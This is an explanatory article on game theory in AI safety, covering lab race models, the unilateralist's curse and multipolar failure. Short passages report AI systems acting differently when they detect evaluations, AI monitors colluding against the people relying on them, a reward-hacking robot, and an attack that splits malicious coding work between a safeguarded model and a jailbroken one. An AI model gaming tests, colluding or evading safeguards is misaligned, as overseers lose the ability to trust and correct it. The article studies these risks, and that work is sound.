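# Game theory in AI safety: reasoning about nations, companies, researchers and AI models that respond to one another

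## How does a game differ from one agent's choice?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The field took shape in 1944 with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which treated economic life as a set of games of strategy. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, use it to study frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), states that fear falling behind, regulators and the firms they inspect, and AI systems themselves. The reason, according to AI Safety Book's textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems*, is that agents who each act sensibly can together produce an outcome none of them wants, so making each AI system reliable doesn't remove every risk.

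In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A player is anyone who makes one of those choices, such as a state, a company, a researcher or an AI system. Many hard decisions are not games. In *The Rules of the Game*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2005) gives the example of an electric company deciding whether to order a power plant based on a forecast of demand ten years out. The company faces much uncertainty but no opponent, because demand doesn't react to its plans. If a public utility commission starts pressing the company over its capacity, the same decision can become a game.

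A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry shows how an opponent can complicate a choice. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use another, and cobras kill 20% on the last. If he is alone, he should take the safe bridge. Now suppose he is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer waits on the far bank at whichever bridge she thinks he'll use. She has reason to wait at the safe bridge because it is the obvious choice, and that gives him a reason to risk the rocks. But she can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

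The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities. The fugitive needs probabilities that make every bridge an equally good place for the pursuer to wait. If she wants him dead and doesn't care how, they are about 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the bridge with rocks and 37% for the bridge with cobras. He chooses the cobra bridge most often, even though its own hazard is the greatest, and he survives about 60% of the time. With no pursuer, he would take the safe bridge and always survive.

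Treating an opponent's response as a chance event, like the weather, can also give the wrong answer. Rasmusen imagines a new dry cleaner deciding whether to open in a town that already has one. A recession comes with probability 0.3, and the established firm may respond with high prices or a price war. If prices stay high, the newcomer expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, in thousands of dollars. In a price war it expects 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−160) = −118. A planner who gives the two responses even odds gets an average of −18 and stays out. But the established firm chooses its response after the newcomer opens. It would then lose an expected 68 in a price war and earn an expected 82 with high prices, so it will keep prices high and the newcomer should enter.

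Some theorists see less difference between games and other decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who regards other people's acts as facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters, and thinks they call for no special kind of rationality. The dry-cleaner case fits his view well enough, because the planner's mistake was to set the odds without considering what the old firm stood to gain. But people, unlike storms, have aims that help predict their acts, and they can try to predict whoever is predicting them.

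To describe a game, a modeller has to say who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when it acts, and what the payoffs are. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, by that player's own standards. A strategy is a complete plan, covering even situations that never come up. Rasmusen gives a good reason for including those situations. In 1936 Germany remilitarised the Rhineland and France did not fight. Rasmusen argues that if France's strategy had been to fight only if Germany moved in, Germany would have stayed out and France still would not have fought. France's action would have been the same, but Germany would have acted differently because it was responding to France's strategy.

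### Two labs and a prize

The remaining terms are easier to learn from an example. Two labs are developing the same powerful AI system, and each must choose to be Careful or Fast. The winner's prize is worth 100. A lone Fast lab always beats a Careful one; if both labs make the same choice, each has an expected prize of 50. The risk of disaster is zero if both are Careful, 15% if one is Fast and 20% if both are. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each lab L = 100, whichever of them caused it. The numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs follow from them:

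- If both are Careful, each expects 50.
- If one is Fast, it expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. Its Careful rival wins nothing and shares the disaster, so it expects −0.15 × 100 = −15.
- If both are Fast, each expects 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100 = 20.

A payoff table sets this out, with Lab A's payoff first in each cell.

| | Lab B Careful | Lab B Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A Careful** | 50, 50 | −15, 70 |
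| **Lab A Fast** | 70, −15 | 20, 20 |

The economist Thomas Schelling (2010), in *Game Theory*, thought that this kind of table was probably the theory's great contribution to social science, and compared it to the equals sign in algebra. Rasmusen warns that finding the payoffs to fill in the table is often the hardest part of modelling a real situation.

If Lab B chooses Careful, Lab A gets 50 from Careful and 70 from Fast. If B chooses Fast, A gets −15 from Careful and 20 from Fast. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the others do. A's best response is Fast in both cases, which makes Fast a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose Fast and each gets 20.

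This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. Let u(s, r) be a player's payoff when it plays s and the others play r. A strategy s* is a best response to r if u(s*, r) ≥ u(s, r) for every available s. At an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Both labs prefer 50 each to 20 each, and outsiders presumably prefer no risk of disaster to a 20% risk. The Careful pair is Pareto superior to the Fast pair, meaning that at least one player is better off and nobody is worse off. But the Careful pair isn't stable, because either lab can gain 20 by switching to Fast on its own.

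Games with this structure are prisoner's dilemmas. In the standard example, a prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) entry gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. If Careful counts as cooperation, the two labs' payoffs meet this condition, with 70 > 50 > 20 > −15.

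Without a rival, a lab with the same technology and the same fear of disaster is certain to win the prize if it is Careful, and gets 100. If it is Fast, it expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70, so it chooses Careful. Going Fast can't improve its chance of winning, and loses it 15 in expected prize and another 15 in expected damage. When a lab has a Careful rival, going Fast raises its expected prize from 50 to 85, which more than makes up for the 15 in expected damage. An observer who sees a lab racing therefore can't conclude that it is reckless or doesn't believe in the danger, because the same preferences would lead it to be Careful if it had no rival.

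Lab A's calculation also leaves out the effect of its choice on Lab B. When A switches from Careful to Fast against a Careful rival, A gains 20 and B loses 65, of which 50 is expected prize and 15 is expected damage. B's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit to others that a player does not count when choosing. If B is already Fast, A gains 35 by switching and B loses 50. The first lab's switch to Fast lowers the two labs' combined payoff from 100 to 55, and the second lab's switch lowers it to 40. These totals exclude the harm a disaster would do to people outside both companies.

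Because Fast is dominant, neither lab needs to predict the other. A lab that treated its rival's choice as a coin toss would still choose Fast, and given its aims, that would be the right choice. But it would overlook that its rival is reasoning from the same table, and that an arrangement that kept both labs Careful would be worth 30 to each.

A dominant strategy doesn't always create a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each of many rounds. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe yields 2.4 a round and Safe yields 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe yields 2 and Safe yields 0.6. Unsafe is therefore dominant in every round, but two Unsafe companies also do better than two Safe ones, so no single round poses a dilemma. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock.

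*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same two-player game and gives the rules for the end of the race. The company with more progress wins 100, a tie splits the prize equally, and each company's own risk of disaster depends on how often it chose Unsafe. Two companies that always choose Safe can expect 59 each over the whole race. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. When p is above about 13%, both companies would do better if they both always chose Safe.

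### Stag hunt and chicken

If only the ranking of outcomes matters, two players with two choices each can face 144 different games, and just 12 of these are symmetric, meaning that the game is the same for both players. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks framed as games, concentrates on six of the 12, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. It defends symmetry by arguing that a regulator and a firm differ in power but must still decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. That seems fair for questions of trust, but it leaves out who moves first and who can punish whom, which matter a good deal in regulation.

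The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Both hunters prefer the first, but the definition of equilibrium isn't enough to predict which will occur. Some writers call the game a trust dilemma because the outcome depends on whether the hunters trust each other. With these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. At even odds the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare a certain 3, so two hunters who would both rather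 have stag may well go home with hares. The two-lab example also becomes a stag hunt if L is large enough.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. INFORMS (2011), the operations research society, published an analysis of an American budget standoff under the name "Budget Chicken". One possible set of payoffs is this:

| | Other yields | Other presses on |
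|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Press on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to press on if the other yields, but if both press on, each gets their worst outcome. The game has two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other presses on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, which uses mixed strategies, each driver presses on 10% of the time with these payoffs. Each then does equally well by yielding or pressing on, and they crash in one meeting out of a hundred. Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma in its worst outcome, so a driver who is sure the other will press on should yield, whereas a lab in the two-lab example that is sure its rival will be Fast should be Fast too.

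### Order, repetition and hidden information

The tables so far assume simultaneous play, in which neither player sees the other's move before choosing. If one company settles its plans in January and its competitor in June, their moves still count as simultaneous as long as neither can see what the other decided. In sequential play, the later player sees the earlier move. Suppose Lab A chooses first and Lab B watches. B will go Fast whatever A does, because it gets 70 instead of 50 if A doesn't go Fast and 20 instead of −15 if A does. A can work this out, so it goes Fast too, and the outcome is the same as in simultaneous play. Order does matter in the other two games. A hunter who visibly sets off after the stag gives the partner a reason to follow, and a driver who is first to rule out swerving leaves the other no better option than to swerve.

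Lab B could do better if it could bind itself to copy whatever A does. A would then get 50 from Careful and 20 from Fast, so it would pick Careful. But once A has been Careful, B gains 20 by breaking its promise. Game theorists call an ordinary promise cheap talk. B needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that it will have reason, or be bound, to keep when the time comes.

Promises carry some weight in a repeated game, because a player's choice today can affect how others behave tomorrow. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, pointed out that this was weak evidence about a game played once. He also distinguished repeated games with a known last round from those without one. If the last round is known,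 both players have reason to defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they have reason to defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round, though Nash doubted that people could reason back through a hundred moves. If there is no known last round, it can be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two labs in that position would compare a single payoff of 70 followed by 20s with a steady 50, and their choice would depend on how much they care about later rounds.

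Game theory also distinguishes two ways players can lack information. With imperfect information, a player doesn't know what moves others have made. For example, a lab can't see whether its rival is being Careful. With incomplete information, a player doesn't know the game itself, such as how much its rival would mind a disaster. Doubts about the game can do harm even when they are mistaken. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt prefers stag but thinks there is a 30% chance that the other only ever hunts hare. Hunting stag is then worth at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 3 guaranteed by hunting hare, so both hunt hare. On the encyclopedia's reading, Hobbes saw the same logic in a world without government, where people with no ill will strike first because they can't rule out that others might.

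### What "rational" assumes

Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, in a weaker sense than the everyday one. A rational player can rank outcomes and work out which actions are likely to lead to which outcomes, and it picks the action that best serves that ranking given what the others do. It doesn't need to deliberate or even have a mind; the encyclopedia's list of possible agents includes a bee, a firm and a country. It also doesn't need to be selfish, because the payoffs describe whatever the player cares about.

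The encyclopedia illustrates this with two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants to feed the children of Bogota. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names her own. Each saint does better for her children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so both do, and the agency gives the least. The same could happen to two labs that only want AI to go well for everyone. If each believes the world would be much better off with itself in the lead, it can honestly write the same numbers in the two-lab table.

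Caring about the rival, by contrast, changes the payoffs. Suppose each lab adds one third of the other's payoff to its own. Mutual Careful is now worth 66.7 to each lab and a lone Fast lab gets 65, so a lab no longer gains by going Fast when its rival is Careful. But a lab that expects its rival to be Fast still gets 26.7 from Fast and only 8.3 from Careful, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Careful is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a lab gives the rival's payoff more than 70% of the weight it gives its own.

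## Which AI safety problems are games?

Two questions are enough to tell whether most AI safety problems need game theory. Would the best action change if some other party behaved differently? And does that party react to what the decision-maker does? If both answers are yes, the problem is a game. If only the first is yes, a good forecast is enough, as it was for Rasmusen's power company.

In the first question, "behaving differently" has to cover dropping out and making binding commitments, or we could miss games that have a dominant strategy. Fast is dominant in the two-lab example, so it is Lab A's better choice whether Lab B is Fast or Careful. But A would do better to be Careful if B dropped out or bound itself to copy A.

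States face such decisions when they consider an agreement. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single complex, with inspections to make sure nobody secretly builds up power or steals the models. For a government deciding whether to join, joining is a good choice if the others will comply but a dangerous one if a rival keeps a hidden project, and the other governments are also judging whether it will comply.

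A company might have to decide whether to spend another three months testing a finished model. The delay does little harm to its business if competitors are waiting too, but it may lose many customers if they aren't. Those competitors are also watching this company's release dates.

Researchers have to decide what to publish. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) recounts that he first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project began. He changed his decision because of what he thought another party was doing, not because of any change in the physics. He later concluded that he had overestimated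 the German threat.

Testing an AI system can be a game between the system and the people testing it. If the system has aims that its developers would reject, it benefits from behaving well while they are watching but may not benefit afterwards, and developers who suspect this will disguise their tests. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, cites several studies in which language models behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation. AI systems can also be in a game with each other. When a self-driving car detects an ambulance, it must pull over to the left or the right. The better side depends on what the other cars do, which depends on what they expect the first car to do.

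Much of AI safety research deals with problems that aren't games. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for each gram of dirt it collects, and it learns to tip the dirt out and collect it again. The fault is in the training objective. It would exist even if the company had no competitors, and it doesn't change when engineers look for it. Making a vision system work in fog is mostly not a game either, since fog doesn't respond to cameras. But such problems can become games. How long the engineers spend looking for the robot's fault may depend on a competitor's schedule, and a sufficiently capable system might notice the search and hide the fault.

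### From safe systems to safe groups

Even if engineers fixed every fault of that kind, the games would remain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as getting an individual AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. If two principals want incompatible things, their perfectly aligned systems will pursue those things, perhaps faster than the principals could themselves. One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if everybody's assistant did it, restaurants would appear fully booked while half their tables were empty.

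Hammond and colleagues also argue that aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disasters. They classify group failures by how closely the agents' objectives match and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same objective. Driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if each driver picks a side. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on what they describe as the Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Teaching the models opposite rules made this result very likely, but it clearly shows that drivers can fail together even when each follows a rule that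 works where everyone else follows it. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other.

They are less hopeful about conflict, which they define as any outcome, among agents with partly different objectives, that could be improved for some without making others worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, overfished lakes and two labs that both choose Fast. Making the agents more capable won't necessarily help, since the trouble comes from what they want. An AI system that is better at finding compromises may also be better at extortion.

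Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that sets prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. According to research that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. A program that learns from experience can come to collude without being told to, because it may find that undercutting a neighbour starts a price war and that matching a high price doesn't. Margins alone can't prove that this happened, but collusion would explain the larger rise in markets with two competitors, where it should be easiest.

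In AI safety, collusion matters most for supervision. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another's work, and these proposals fail if the two systems cooperate against the people who rely on the check.

Some failures of groups of AI systems involve little strategy between the systems. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers split malicious coding jobs between Claude 3 Opus (a capable model with strict safeguards) and a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Claude 3 Opus did the difficult parts and the weaker model did the plainly harmful parts. Either model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. One person was using both models, so the models weren't playing a game with each other. The game is between that person and the developers, who test their models one at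 a time even though an attacker can combine them.

Capable, well-aligned systems might spot these traps and help their owners avoid them, and Hammond and colleagues agree that AI could mediate disputes and monitor agreements. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider whether we can rely on people to coordinate once they have powerful AI. They cite the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as evidence that we can. Their evidence against is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. They leave the question open and recommend preparing in advance. The speeds involved give some support to that advice, since the ozone treaty came 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, whereas the crash took less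 than an hour. Tilli adds that human societies limit failures of cooperation through evolved dispositions, social norms and laws, and that AI agents mostly have no equivalents yet.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also do harm when all its members share a goal and sincerely pursue it. Suppose five research teams have each found the same easy way to strip the safeguards from AI models, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team wants to publish only if it is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes the method. That chance would be 10% with one team and 88% with twenty.

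Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model an initiative has a true value V*, and each of N agents sees V* plus a random error. Each acts if what it sees is positive. If V* is negative and p is the chance that one agent sees a positive value anyway, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, and four agents are enough to make the mistake about as likely as not. This happens because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even though no agent in the model is selfish and errors in both directions are equally likely. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the goods are worth.

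The teams have no conflict of interest, but they are still in a game, because how cautious each should be depends on the others. A team's decision to publish makes a difference only if every other team has decided against publishing, which is evidence that the team is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each agent should be when the true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1.

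The formula holds only if the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams rely on the same faulty safety check, they will tend to be wrong together, and the probability of release falls back towards 10%. The curse also applies when any one party can block something good. If a safety agreement needs every company's signature, the most pessimistic company decides whether it goes ahead.

One remedy is for the teams to pool their evidence before anyone acts. This takes time, and the teams may not know about each other. When the dispute is over dangerous information, sharing it may cause the harm they are trying to avoid. The teams may also still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

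A team can raise its own threshold without talking to anyone, as in the calculation above. But it has to estimate how many others could publish and how reliable their judgement is. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this well.

The other suggestion is that each team keep its own opinion but let the group decide, through existing laws, a vote, or a guess at how a vote would go. If three of the five teams in the example had to agree before publication, the harmful method would be published less than 1% of the time. But a vote also blocks good results. Suppose a result is worth publishing but each team has only a 40% chance of recognising that. The result would be published 92% of the time if any team could publish alone, but only 32% of the time if a majority had to agree.

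Someone must also decide who gets a vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result favours optimists, because anyone who thought the work too dangerous to start is left out. That seems a serious problem in AI, where the people most worried about a technology may have refused to build it. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country that likes the initiative most can allow it.

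Deference has worked at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

But Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who turned out to be wrong. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Another post,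 *rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, points out that the curse doesn't apply to every agent, because those who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously. This follows from the thresholds above, but it doesn't establish whether real research teams make that allowance.

### How the framing entered AI safety

Strategists used game theory to think about nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. AI Safety Book begins its reading list on collective action with Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of how states use the threat of force to bargain. Technical research on AI safety, by contrast, usually started with one AI system and one human.

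The strategic view entered AI safety largely through AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. Andrew Critch describes part of this history in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and others in which developers cut back on safety to keep up in a race. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe later distinguished accidents and misuse from "structural risk", danger that comes from how the parties' relationship is structured. In 2020, Dafoe and researchers at Google DeepMind published a list of open problems in cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate. Jesse Clifton's research agenda from the same year covered conflict between advanced AI systems.

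Critch wrote a set of stories about multipolar failure, meaning disaster in a world with several powerful players. In one, companies adopt AI software that does the work of managers. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, and the automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. In another, the software replaces engineers first, with the same ending. Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the process no matter which company takes each step, so correcting or shutting down one system may not stop it.

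The stories help show where problems might arise, but they are weaker as evidence that alignment isn't enough. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training, so the systems in the story may have been misaligned from the start. His shorter story about war is clearer evidence. Two countries build systems to detect an attack and promise total retaliation, and one false alarm kills everyone, whether a machine or a human official gives the order. Better detectors would make this less likely, but the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause.

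### Would one dominant AI end the game?

All of this assumes there will be several players. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a competing view, the "dominance doctrine". It holds that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to neutralise every opponent's defences easily. If that AI is well aligned and nobody can challenge it, there may be no rivals left for game theory to describe. Beren Millidge writes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that this prospect makes the problem "very simple" in one sense, because only one system has to be aligned.

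This objection is reasonable if it concerns the world after somebody has won, but it doesn't cover the race beforehand. As Millidge explains, the people who can align the AI must also build it before anyone else does, and they have to decide how much safety to give up for speed without knowing exactly how far ahead they are.

Millidge argues that a leader can gain control by being first only if its AI doubles in capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the lead is six months. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as a rival's when the rival reaches the leader's starting point. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI is only four times as capable. The leader must then use this advantage to take control before the rival's AI takes off too, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's computers, and the rival has strong reason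 to prepare for that.

Other states can also interfere. In one scenario from the post on the geopolitical singularity, a leading AI project wins because the other nuclear powers accept token concessions and underestimate the danger, which gives the project several more months to improve in secret. If they had attacked or carried out serious sabotage, the outcome might have been different. Amadori and colleagues find that even people who hope for an American-led victory generally don't predict one with confidence. They regard China as a serious contender and think the US must try to stay ahead.

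The belief that a race will have only one winner can itself make the race worse. In the two-lab example, a lab with a Careful rival gains 20 by switching to Fast. If the prize is worth 200 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the lab gains 55 by switching.

Even if one system succeeded, it might not remain a single system with one owner. According to Critch and Krueger, outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about what to do with the system. The creators will also be able to make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to build their own. An AI with a decisive advantage could perhaps prevent the copying, but that wouldn't settle who controls the AI. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which someone inside the winning country, perhaps an engineer who has planted a backdoor, uses the system to take power.

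A single winner might not be safer, even with good alignment. *the polarity problem draft*, an essay comparing a world with one dominant AI to a world with many AIs, notes that people could be casualties of a long war between AI systems even if many of them were aligned. But people are less likely to lose all influence when there are several powers, since they can join coalitions as small states do. The essay concludes that many AIs become the safer option as lasting conflict between them becomes less likely. Choosing between one AI and many therefore requires predicting how the many would treat each other.

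## Why do rivals who fear a disaster still take risks?

Real developers can choose any level of caution between Careful and Fast, the only two options in the two-lab example. The model that Critch cites shows why rivals who all fear a disaster may still accept a large risk of one. It first appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. These probabilities depend only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish.

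A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

### The follower's threat

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − d. It has two options:

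- If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its project succeeds with a probability of almost s − d, so it gets about s − d.
- If it concedes, the leader's project succeeds with probability s, so the follower gets (1 − e)s.

The follower is indifferent between overtaking and staying behind when s − d = (1 − e)s, which gives s = d/e. If the leader were safer than this, the follower would do better to overtake, and if the leader were less safe, it would still win but run a needless risk. The leader therefore chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1.

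With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake with safety just under 0.2 and get a payoff of about 0.2, or concede and get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that at this level the follower's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

The threat works only if the follower stays fast. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a more general model and shows that in this special case the follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, which is 0.2 here. The two scores are then tied. The leader wins the tie, but would lose the race if it took any extra precaution.

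Neither team gains from the 60% risk. The leader would still win if both teams were completely safe, because it is more capable. It would then get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the teams can't both stay completely safe, because the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, take the lead and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

A closer race is more dangerous. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability of disaster rises to 80%. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. A lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

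Fear of disaster lowers the risk in this model, because e is how much a team minds losing divided by how much it minds a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100. Losing to the rival is then 100 worse than winning and a disaster is 200 worse, so e is 0.5. If the team values a disaster at −300 instead, e is 0.25, and the risk with a lead of 0.2 falls from 60% to 20%. The leader would be completely safe only if it valued a disaster at −400 or lower. So two teams can each think a disaster much worse than losing and still run a substantial risk of one.

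### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how risky the race is before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and cutting corners gains a team little. The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. With µ = 1.5, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

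| | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own capabilities or their rivals'.

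The case of complete ignorance also shows why the number of teams matters. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε to its own project, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). More rivals therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so expects to lose less from the added risk, while the gain from a cut at any given safety level stays the same.

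Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in the position of a team that doesn't know its own capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. The danger is that a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams can therefore make the race safer if µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding the winner, is large. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When every team's capability is public, the danger is greatest when the leading teams are closely matched, which is more likely with more teams.

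The paper recommends building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety brings little advantage. It presents the case for secrecy as less clear, because secrecy can lower the risk in some conditions but also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky, and this changes the conclusion about secrecy. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

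e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly raises the chance of winning.

Information about a rival can raise or lower the risk. If it reveals a wide gap in capability, both states may ease off, but if it reveals a narrow one, they may drop their precautions. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is below that.

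When capabilities are public, the states that cut corners are closely matched. If luck plays a larger part, each of them gains less by cutting corners, so both soon become more careful. When capabilities are private, a state that knows it is weak cuts corners in the hope of winning, and with luck it sometimes does. As in the earlier model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but states can hardly choose not to know their own strength.

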